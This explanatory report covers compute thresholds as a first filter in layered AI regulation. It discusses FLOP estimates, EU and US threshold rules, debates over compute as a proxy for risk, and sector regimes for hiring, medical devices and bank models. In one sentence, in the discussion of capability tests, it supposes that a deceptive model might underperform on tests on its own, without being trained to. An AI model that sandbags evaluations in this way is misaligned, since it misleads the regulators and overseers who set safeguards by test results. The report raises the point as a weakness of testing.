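# Compute thresholds as a first filter in layered AI regulation

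## What are compute thresholds, sector rules and layered regulation?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train an AI model, above which a legal duty or presumption applies. The European Union sets one at 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a company whose model exceeds it takes on extra testing and reporting duties. Sector rules govern the use of AI in a particular field, such as medicine, banking or hiring, regardless of the model's size. A layered framework combines compute thresholds and sector rules, usually with a few other triggers, so that different duties apply to different models, companies and uses.

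Most of the debate concerns general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The most capable of these at any given time are called frontier models. Statutes often define a frontier model by a compute threshold, so a model can legally count as a frontier model without being among the most capable, and vice versa.

### Counting the operations

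A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them step by step as computers process data, which for a language model is split into tokens (words or pieces of words). Each adjustment takes arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. Training compute is the total arithmetic done during training. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single calculation in the number format that computers use for decimals.

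Chip speed is a rate, measured in operations per second, while compute is a total. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare chip speed to the speed of a car and compute to the distance traveled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that pace, a single A100 would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, which is why developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

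People who know the field still confuse total operations with operations per second. A client note from the law firm WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), describes training compute as a number of operations "per second", and *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the same mistake about a California bill. A threshold in operations per second would pick out powerful machines, regardless of how they were used.

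For a rough total, engineers use a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, explains that the factor of six comes from two stages of work on each token. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. In the backward pass, the computer works out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token.

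Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is well above a threshold of 10^25 and about a third of the way to one of 10^26. The example is close to Meta's largest model of 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that this model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues compared the short formula with a finer calculation that accounts for the length of the training texts, which gave 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference of about 6%.

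The formula is still in everyday use. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies it to a range of smaller open models. For example, Qwen3-8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of the European threshold. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, N is the number of active parameters. If the 400-billion-parameter model above used only 40 billion for each token, its total would drop to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, below both thresholds.

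Someone who does not know a model's design can estimate its compute from the hardware instead, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieved. In guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) gives the example of an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. At 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilization, that is about 10^23 FLOP. Developers may use either method, or another of their own, provided that in their best judgment the estimate is accurate to within 30%. That margin matters only when an estimate is close to a threshold. For the model at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, it runs from about 2.5 to 4.7 × 10^25, which does not change the model's classification.

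Deciding which operations belong in the total is harder, and Pistillo and colleagues report that no agreed standard exists. Published estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long phase in which a model learns from broad data. Developers then train the model further to improve it, which is called post-training. Heim and Koessler would leave post-training out, partly because in 2024 it typically added only about 1% to the compute used. The share has since grown in some models. Erben and colleagues put it at about 20% of the compute budget for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

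EU law counts compute cumulatively, and the European Commission wants developers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's abilities. If a developer uses another model to write 100 training texts, keeps the best ten and does not publish the data, the compute for all 100 counts towards the total. The total excludes compute used for safety testing, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs a smaller model learns from, a technique called distillation. Different definitions can therefore give the same model different totals, and near a threshold the choice of definition determines whether the law applies.

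### Where the law can attach

Training compute is a property of a model, and models are only one of the things to which legislators can attach duties. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) considers each part of the production chain as a target for law, from chip designers through cloud companies and data suppliers to model developers. Laws and proposals repeatedly attach duties to the same five things.

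- The model. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the state's governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A capability threshold attaches here too: if tests show that a model can, say, give real help with building a weapon, its developer must add safeguards.
- The developer. A developer-based trigger tests the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest annual spending on AI research and development above some set amount. A company over the line would then answer for its small models as well as its large ones.
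- The use. A rule on AI in hiring binds an employer who screens applicants with software, whether the model behind the software took 10^20 operations to train or 10^26.
- The compute provider. A cloud company that rents out chips can have a duty to check who its customers are, or to report very large training runs.
- The harm, after the event. An injured person can sue, or the state can. Senate Bill 1047 would have let California's attorney general seek damages from a developer whose failure to take reasonable care led to mass casualties or to more than $500 million in damage.

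The first four mostly prevent harm, while the last responds to it. The Institute for Law & AI treats the choice between these approaches as one of the basic ones in designing AI policy. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that compute could matter even in a lawsuit, because a court might treat a very large training run as a sign that the developer could have foreseen the harm.

A law's trigger determines whom it covers, and lawmakers choose the duties it imposes separately. A statute can cover a company because of a fact about one of its models, then regulate the company's security practices as a whole. It can also cover companies based on their size, then require them to examine each model. Many arguments that seem to be about compute thresholds are about the duties those thresholds trigger.

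### What makes a framework layered

In a layered framework, several of these triggers operate together, each with its own duties. Compute usually serves as a first filter, an easy, early test that decides which models get closer scrutiny but not what finally happens to them. Heim and Koessler propose using a compute threshold to identify models that warrant regulators' attention and capability tests to help determine what safeguards those models need, with other AI rules operating alongside. They add that in a full framework, most requirements should not depend on training compute at all.

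Different layers of regulation would apply to the model with 400 billion parameters at different stages. Suppose a country sets its first filter at 10^25. The developer can calculate from the planned number of parameters and tokens that the model will cross the line, so it notifies the regulator before training starts. After training, the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities. If the tests find none, the matter may end there. If they find that the model could help a novice make a pathogen, the developer must add safeguards because of that result, rather than because the training compute was 3.6 × 10^25. Later, a hospital builds the model into a diagnostic tool. Medical rules govern the tool, as they would if the model were a thousandth of the size. If the tool injures a patient, a court decides who pays.

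A single trigger can also be layered. The final version of Senate Bill 1047 would have applied to a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. The bill would not have covered a model trained with that much compute for less money.

### Where compute triggers came from

In May 2023, before any government had adopted a compute threshold, leaders of OpenAI proposed a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, as a starting point for governing very powerful AI. Microsoft suggested the same month that a compute threshold might be the best option then available. Pistillo and colleagues trace both proposals and identify Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, as the first working example of a compute threshold.

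The order (Federal Register, 2023) set a general threshold of 10^26 operations for models, and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of organisms. Companies developing models above these thresholds had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the finished parameters from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The order did not require them to get permission to train. Both thresholds applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined better technical conditions.

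A separate threshold applied to hardware. Anyone who acquired or possessed a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second had to report its existence and location. Speed was the right measure here because the rule concerned what a cluster could do. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in under 12 days. Real training runs achieve roughly 20% to 60% of peak speed, according to Erben and colleagues, so it would take between three and eight weeks.

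The order was itself modestly layered. It required the Department of Commerce to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. A separate part, which had no compute threshold, dealt with how AI is used. It required agencies responsible for critical infrastructure to assess the risks of AI in their own sectors, and the Treasury to publish advice for financial institutions on AI and cybersecurity.

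President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. That figure remains in the official text consolidated to July 27, 2026, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. In the United States, the states took the lead, and three had enacted safety statutes for frontier developers by August 2026, according to the policy group ARI (2026).

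### Coverage and burden

Two measures help in judging any of these designs. Coverage is the share of models, companies or uses posing the targeted risk that are subject to the rules. Burden is the expense and work the rules create for companies and regulators, including duplicated and unnecessary work.

Suppose developers release 20 models in a year, and eight of them pose the risk that a law is meant to address. The law's threshold catches ten models, six of them risky. Coverage is six out of eight, or 75%. The two risky models it misses are cases of under-inclusion. The four harmless models it catches are cases of over-inclusion, and the work spent on them is part of the burden. If two authorities each require a separate report on the same incident, the second report also adds to the burden, even when the model is dangerous and both authorities have good reason to be interested.

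With a single threshold, reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other. Heim and Koessler note that a low threshold may be over-inclusive and a high one under-inclusive, and that nobody knows with much confidence how risky models at a given level of compute are. In the invented case, nobody would have the list of eight risky models to check against. A regulator sees which models it caught but learns about the risky ones it missed mainly when something goes wrong.

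Coverage also depends on which risk is being measured. A threshold that reaches every model able to help with a biological weapon covers that risk completely, but it may cover almost none of the risk that a small program will reject job applicants because of their race.

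## Why use training compute as a first filter and not as the whole test?

Testing a new model is the surest way to find out whether it is dangerous. But tests are slow and expensive, and they require a finished model, so a regulator first has to choose which models to test. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best available basis for that choice but a poor one for most later decisions.

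### Five questions for a regulator

Heim and Koessler divide the design of a rule into five questions. The answers depend on each other.

1. Which risks should the rule counter? In their case, large-scale harm to society.
2. Which models could pose those risks? Advanced general-purpose models.
3. Which metric picks out those models? Training compute.
4. At what value of the metric does concern begin? For example, 10^26 operations.
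5. What must the developers of models above that value do? For example, report them, test them and assess their risks.

A different answer to the first question changes the rest. Heim and Koessler would rely on rules for particular uses to address biased hiring, and on rules for all general-purpose models to address copyright and privacy.

How high to set the threshold depends on how much caution a regulator wants. In mid-2024, the largest known training runs used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. A threshold of 10^26 therefore covered only future models, whose abilities nobody had seen. A threshold of 10^25 also covered the leading models of the time. A threshold of 10^24 would have added a wide safety margin, but it would also have covered many harmless models. Other things being equal, Heim and Koessler favor a higher threshold where the duties are stricter.

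### Six features of training compute

The case for compute as the metric rests on six features.

- It tracks risk. More compute generally produces a more capable model, which can do more damage in the wrong hands. People also rely more on a capable model, so its failures matter more.
- It is easy to measure. The result is a single number that stays meaningful for years, whereas benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, soon go out of date.
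- It is hard to evade without losing ability. With a given design and training method, a developer who cuts compute gets a weaker model. Lowering a model's score on one benchmark costs much less.
- Developers know it before training. They have to budget for the chips, so a regulator can ask for protection against theft while training is still under way.
- Outsiders can check it. Cloud companies already count chip-hours to bill their customers, and can estimate the total without seeing the model's design or data.
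- It tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the compute for a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, and for one of 10^25 about $7 million. Most start-ups and universities cannot spend that much.

Pistillo and colleagues give much the same list but also describe its limits. A company could get around the threshold by training several models below it and combining their outputs, or by moving its training to a country with lighter rules.

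The cost of reaching a fixed compute threshold also falls over time. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of compute a dollar buys on machine learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. If that pace held, the $70 million run would cost $7 million after about seven years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) accepts the argument for a first filter but warns that any fixed threshold will catch a growing number of models. Its median projection was that 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10^26. A threshold that covers so many models would no longer apply only to a few rich companies.

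### From compute to risk

Of the six features, the link to risk matters most and is the most disputed. It runs through two intermediate steps:

training compute → loss → capability → risk

Researchers have found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls along fairly regular curves as compute grows. These curves, called scaling laws, describe past models, and a new design can shift them. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, adds that many scaling laws rest on fewer than 100 data points, because each point requires training a model.

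Lower loss usually means greater ability, but not always. On some tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones. On others, ability seems to appear suddenly, partly because of how tests are scored. A mathematics test that gives no credit for a nearly right answer can make steady improvement look like a jump. According to Hooker, skill at writing code has grown predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have grown erratically. A regulator therefore cannot use scaling laws to calculate how much compute a model needs before it can help someone make a pathogen.

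A model's abilities are also only a rough guide to its risk. Risk depends on conditions outside the model: how many people want to misuse it and can get access to it, whether the same ability helps defenders more than attackers, and how well hospitals, banks and governments cope with an attack.

Errors build up along the chain. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three links is a linear relationship with a correlation of 0.8, and that their errors are unrelated. The correlation between compute and risk is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and compute accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. Nobody has measured the real figures. Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

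### Matching the duty to the proxy

They address this weakness with a matching principle. A crude proxy should trigger duties that are light and easy to reverse, while a better proxy may trigger duties that are burdensome and final. This limits the damage from a mistake. In the invented example of a threshold that catches ten models, four of them harmless, the damage depends on what the law requires of the developers of those four.

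If the duty is to notify the regulator, four companies fill in an unnecessary form, but the regulator learns about upcoming models.

Evaluating a model takes more skilled staff and time than measuring its training compute. But it provides information that the compute figure doesn't, and a developer whose model turns out to be harmless can drop the remaining duties.

Security measures are a harder case because they are already a safeguard. But the theft of a model's parameters can't be undone, and the most revealing tests can be run only after training. Heim and Koessler would therefore let compute trigger security measures as a precaution, provided the developer may relax them once tests show the model is safe enough.

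A release ban would keep four harmless products off the market, and regulators could not tell from the compute figures which four. Under the principle, they need evidence about what the model can do before they ban its release.

Heim and Koessler allow an exception for thresholds so high that only a few well-resourced companies exceed them. For instance, they would use a compute threshold to decide which large cloud companies must check their customers' identities.

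Other proposals abandon the principle altogether. Pistillo and colleagues cite one for a moratorium on training any model with more than 10^24 operations. Its supporters may accept that compute is a crude proxy but disagree with supporters of a first filter about how large the danger is. If a single missed model could cause an irreversible catastrophe, wrongly allowing one training run could do far more harm than wrongly forbidding many.

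Regulators in other fields commonly screen by a rough number. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before carrying out a full ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create for society.

### How other metrics compare

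A better proxy for risk than training compute would make a better filter if it also had compute's other five features. Heim and Koessler rated several candidates, five of which are in the table. Their ratings are first judgments, not measurements.

| Metric | Tracks risk | Easy to measure | Hard to evade | Known before training | Outsiders can check | Tracks cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High | High |
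| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium | Medium to high |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium | Medium to high |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No | Medium | Medium to high |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium | Medium |

Capability tests come closer to measuring what a regulator wants to know, but the paper's discussion of them is more negative than its ratings. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the result, and a model may have an ability that a test fails to find. A developer can choose favorable tests or train a model to underperform on them, and a deceptive model might underperform without that training. These weaknesses would matter more in the stage after the first filter than in the filter itself, because the later test results determine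 which safeguards a developer must add.

Cost is the other obstacle to testing everything. Transformer's autumn 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that dropping the filter would force developers to run thousands of evaluations on models that plainly pose no such risk. Many start-ups could not afford that, though large companies could.

Risk estimates directly address the likelihood and severity of harm. There is little historical data on general-purpose AI, and it can go wrong in a huge range of ways, so these estimates rely heavily on expert judgment. They also take too much work to serve as a quick screen.

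Effective compute adjusts training compute for improvements in method. If a new technique halves the compute needed for a given performance, a run of 10^25 operations counts as 2 × 10^25 under the old technique. It is hard to choose which measure of performance to hold fixed. Effective compute based on loss is little more informative about risk than ordinary compute, and basing it on a benchmark brings in the benchmark's faults. Publishing the figure could also reveal a company's technical progress to its rivals. Heim and Koessler thought the idea promising but advised regulators not to use it yet.

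User numbers are a good guide to how much harm an accident could do, since a fault in a popular product affects many people. But they are available only after release, so regulators can't use them to assess the risk from a model that someone steals before then. Heim and Koessler suggest using them alongside compute to catch models that are widely used but not especially large.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

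Regulators can combine these metrics. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) keep compute thresholds as the filter and capability thresholds as the trigger for safeguards or a pause. They add a risk threshold, which sets the amount and likelihood of harm that society will accept.

Other industries already use risk thresholds. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. AI risk estimates are too unreliable to support a rule like that, so Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds mostly to help set capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first state the acceptable risk of, say, a biological attack. Analysts would then map the ways a model could contribute to one and estimate how capable it would have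 to be to push the risk past that limit. That estimate becomes the capability threshold. Compute only helps decide which models to test and plays no part in setting the threshold.

Koessler and colleagues also found that companies that had published capability thresholds by 2024 seemed to consider mainly whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, and much less how likely that harm was. Leaving out likelihood can make a threshold too strict, because other barriers may prevent the harm.

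In the legal account by Pistillo and colleagues, crossing the threshold only creates a presumption that a model may be dangerous, which is consistent with using compute as a first filter. Under existing law, they think compute could help settle more than whether a developer could have foreseen a harm, but always as one piece of evidence among several. If a company has publicly promised to strengthen its safeguards as a model's potential for misuse grows, a court might consider training compute in deciding what the promise required. More speculatively, the US Food and Drug Administration could treat a large change in training compute as one sign that a medical device needs a new review.

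Pistillo and colleagues argue that any threshold needs a way to change, and they advise Congress to give an agency clear authority to change it. They cite a survey of US agencies, which found that officials were more likely to review a rule when the law set a fixed interval for review. Whether to raise or lower the threshold is harder to settle. Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it, because developers can reach the same ability with less compute. But that progress also brings more small developers within reach of the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler add that the threshold should rise if regulators learn that the models above it are safer than they feared.

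### Hooker's objection

In her essay, written while she led the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, Sara Hooker concludes that compute thresholds in their current form are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper that draws heavily on the essay, argues that compute is not the same as capability and that capability is not the same as risk. Cohere trains and sells models, so it has a stake in such rules.

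Hooker points to small models that are more capable than much larger ones. Aya 23 8B, from her own lab, outperforms BLOOM 176B with about 4.5% of the parameters. Among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the best scores on a public leaderboard rose from an average of about 39% to about 77% in two years.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. By the formula 6 × N × D, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations, the same number as a model with 80 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens. So a small model that beats a large one may not have used less compute. Hooker argues more convincingly that better data and training methods reduce the compute that a given ability requires, and Heim and Koessler agree.

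On risk, she points out that two models can have the same training compute even if only one has had safety training. She also finds no published justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. Her strongest example is the lower threshold of 10^23 that President Biden's executive order set for models trained mainly on biological sequences. xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded that threshold by a factor of six, but it did not appear to pose a clearly different risk from earlier models. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data.

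Supporters reply that a filter only has to send dangerous models on to the next stage without sending too many others. It does not have to measure risk. On this view, several of Hooker's points are much weaker. If two models were trained with equal compute and only one is safe, both go on to testing, which distinguishes them. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, the burden on its developer is limited as long as the duties at that stage are light.

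The reply is much weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because the later stages never examine them and so cannot correct the mistake. Transformer argues that the most worrying abilities will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, where testers can find them before they spread to smaller models. This gives regulators early warning of an ability, but the smaller models that later acquire it remain outside the rules.

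Hooker would keep compute as one part of an index of risk. She grants that it allows comparison across different hardware and that cloud companies could help to check it. Each year, roughly the top 5% to 10% of models on the index would get extra scrutiny, so the number under review would stay predictable and the threshold would adjust as the field changed. But the proposal gives up some of the ease and early notice that make compute attractive as a filter, because a regulator would need data on every model in order to rank them, and a developer could not be sure before training whether its model would make the list.

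*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) attributes part of the problem to thresholds in general, because most risks rise gradually while a threshold is a sharp line, and because numerical rules favour what people can count.

### Claims that depended on pre-training

Much of this debate dates from 2024, when pre-training used nearly all of a typical large model's compute. Several of the supporters' claims relied on that.

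Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They knew that later improvements could help as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, but expected these gains to be incremental and not to let a model skip several generations. They also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, if at all. Transformer observed that the leading language models had consistently been the ones with the most training compute. The claim that nobody can evade a threshold without losing ability also assumes that ability comes mainly from the operations the law counts.

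A model can also gain ability from inference, the compute it uses while answering a question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this threatens the whole approach, because extra inference could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. But a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, might make little use of 100,000 times more inference. Adding inference to the legal total would not be simple, since the amount depends on how people use the model as well as on how its developer made it. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold regimes and found that none of them imposes a duty based on inference.

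Other parts of the 2024 case do not depend on pre-training. Developers can still calculate training compute in advance, and outsiders can still check it. The matching principle also holds for any proxy. If the evidence of 2026 shows that compute has become a cruder proxy, then under that principle the threshold should trigger lighter duties or be paired with a second metric. Transformer had already suggested counting the compute used in inference or in reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. It also suggested covering any model with abilities similar to those of models above the threshold, as versions of California's Senate Bill 1047 did, but called that clause "a bit of a fudge". Someone would have to test a small model to find out whether the clause covers it, and the filter is meant to limit that kind of testing.

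## What can sector rules reach that a compute trigger cannot?

A model that sorts job applicants can be tiny. Suppose an employer has records of a million past applicants, each described by 50 facts such as years of experience, and fits a simple statistical model with one parameter for each fact. The formula 6 × N × D, counting each record as one token, gives 3 × 10^8 operations for a single pass through the records and 3 × 10^10 for 100 passes. A laptop can do that in seconds. The EU's threshold of 10^25 is more than 300 trillion times higher.

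A hiring model trained on the past decisions of managers who favored men will probably learn to favor men too. Reuters reported in 2018 that an experimental Amazon hiring tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's". A credit model can similarly use a borrower's address as a proxy for race. The harm depends on the data, the decision and the applicant's chance to appeal, and hardly at all on compute.

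American civil rights law forbids employers and lenders to discriminate, whatever software they use, but the law is hard to enforce. Few models use race or sex openly, so many cases depend on showing unequal results, which lawyers call disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority.

Abuse images are a similar problem. The image generator in the European Commission's example took about 10^23 operations to train, 1% of the EU threshold. Once the parameters of such a model are public, someone with a good home computer can retrain it on a few photographs to make sexual images of a real person. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found nearly 3,000 illegal AI-made images of child abuse on one dark-web forum. Lawmakers can ban the images or the tools made for producing them. The British government proposed a ban on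 such tools in February 2025.

Supporters of compute thresholds accept all this. Transformer defends them but concedes that they are poorly suited to non-consensual sexual imagery and racial bias. Heim and Koessler want rules on the use of AI in education, hiring and public services as well as rules on models, and they would not use compute thresholds in tort or criminal law. Both kinds of rules can help address bias, because a general-purpose model can carry the same bias into every product that contains it. Tests of the model may find some of that bias, but they can't show what happens when an employer adds its own data and instructions.

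### The model inside the product

Sector regulators have the opposite problem. They examine a product whose most important part may be a general-purpose model that another company trained, runs and keeps changing. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm summary, notes that device makers may be unable to see how an outside model was trained or tested, where it fails, or when its developer updates it. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, points out that the regulator may know no more about the model than the device maker does.

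The American regimes for medical devices and bank models both leave responsibility with the company that puts the model to use. They differ in how much power the regulator has and in what it has done so far about general-purpose models.

### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authority over software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device, which depends on the software's intended purpose, not its training compute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), Congress has excluded software for hospital administration, general wellness and patient records from that definition. It has also excluded some software that advises clinicians, provided they can check the basis for the advice themselves.

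All makers must register, keep a quality system and report adverse events, but their other duties depend on the device's risk class. Most AI devices so far are in the middle risk class, and their makers generally must show the FDA before sale that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one legally on the market. A novel device of low or moderate risk can take a separate route. High-risk devices need full approval, backed by clinical evidence. The FDA has authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology.

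Under this system, a maker that significantly changes a device after review usually has to make a new submission. Since 2022 the law has allowed a "predetermined change control plan", in which the maker describes future changes and how it will check them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without another review. The agency published final guidance on such plans for AI devices in August 2025. They work best for a company that controls its own model, because a maker that rents a general-purpose model can't describe in advance what the model's developer will change.

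As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorized any device based on generative AI, which produces new text or images, though in March it had given "breakthrough" status to a patient-facing application from RecovryAI. But authorized products already contain large adaptable models, known as foundation models. *Foundation Models in AI SaMD*, by the consultancy Innolitics, describes a tool for spotting rib fractures that the FDA cleared for Aidoc in December 2024. Aidoc later announced that the tool derived from its own foundation model. Such a tool need not be generative AI, since software can use a foundation model to flag a scan without generating any text. Innolitics adds that regulatory language in the FDA's clearance records often obscures the presence of these models. In July 2025 the FDA said it would look for ways to tag devices containing them.

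The FDA has further reduced its oversight of some uses. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from January 2026 says the agency intends not to enforce the device rules for software that gives a clinician a single recommendation when only one option is "clinically appropriate", but does not define that phrase. One example in the guidance is software that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft report with a specific diagnostic recommendation, which the clinician can revise. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* observes that the guidance is based on what a tool is for, not how it works. William Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute told Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, that permitting two of the uses in the guidance reverses the FDA's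 2022 position.

A general-purpose model can write a diagnostic summary without active FDA oversight, even if its training took 10^26 operations. The FDA is running a pilot in which some digital devices reach patients before authorization. In return, it expects makers to collect and share performance data, as Hogan Lovells' *FDA opens a CMS-linked side door* explains.

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, has no force as guidance or policy and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. It suggests rating risk by how far the software directs or takes action and how much harm a wrong output could do. A chatbot that explains a cholesterol result would rate low on both measures, while a program that adjusts insulin doses would rate high, even if they used the same general-purpose model.

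Such a device is harder to test than older software because testers can sample only a tiny fraction of the questions patients might type. The paper therefore borrows from how medical schools assess doctors. The maker would first test the finished device against a set of required skills, then confirm the results in real or realistic clinical conditions, for instance by running the device in the background while clinicians treat patients as usual.

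When a device uses another company's foundation model, the FDA holds that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, not just the model, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A new idea, the "Foundation Model Device Master File", would let a model's developer voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about the model. With the developer's permission, a device maker could then refer to the file in its own application without reading it. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this with drug approval, where the supplier of a gel capsule can show its recipe to the FDA and keep it from the drug company. The file would not clear the model for medical use, so each device maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective.

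It is less clear who should monitor the device after release. The FDA asked how to divide that work among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies held responsible for safety and performance because, they argue, a tool's makers are best placed to evaluate it (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The FDA's paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, RAPS's *GenAI* reports. Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance documents followed years later.

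### Bank models

Bank supervisors start from how a bank uses a model. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. The definition includes a credit score but not a simple spreadsheet sum.

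How much scrutiny a model deserves depends on its purpose and how much of the bank's business relies on it. A model that estimates losses on every mortgage the bank holds needs far more attention than one that predicts how many customers will visit a branch. The agencies consider it sound practice to test a model, normally validate it before first use, and have independent experts challenge its assumptions. The bank then compares the model's predictions with actual outcomes and adjusts or replaces the model if it has drifted.

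The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism just for departing from it. The three agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may apply to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. Like a compute threshold, the asset figure is a first filter, and it is a rough one because a small bank can also have a bad model.

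The guidance covers models that banks buy. A vendor may keep its code, data or method secret, but the bank should still understand the model's design and development data, have the model validated, and monitor its results. A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (which carries out tasks in several steps with some independence) because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving", although the same approach would be workable for products built on general-purpose models. The advice on vendors therefore applies to a purchased credit score but not to a purchased language model that reads loan applications, for which a bank must rely on its general risk management.

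An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complains that bankers have to sort out the problem themselves. The agencies plan to ask the public for information on generative and agentic AI, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*. That request was still only planned in July 2026, when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*.

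This regime is also limited in scope because it defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A credit model could pass validation because it predicts defaults well overall, yet still treat one group of applicants unfairly. Fair-lending law addresses that unfairness through different legal tests, so harms within one sector can fall under different rules.

### Biology, where the approaches meet

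President Biden's executive order tried to adapt compute thresholds to a single field, biology, by setting a lower threshold of 10^23 operations. Heim and Koessler judged the idea by asking whether more compute reliably makes models in the field more capable, and how many developers the threshold would cover.

It was unclear whether a compute threshold would suit biological models. Some are narrow tools, such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Researchers had not established scaling laws for these, and data quality mattered much more than it does for general-purpose models. Others, such as ESM3, are language models trained on large amounts of biological data. A threshold might make sense for those, but evidence on scaling was scarce for them too.

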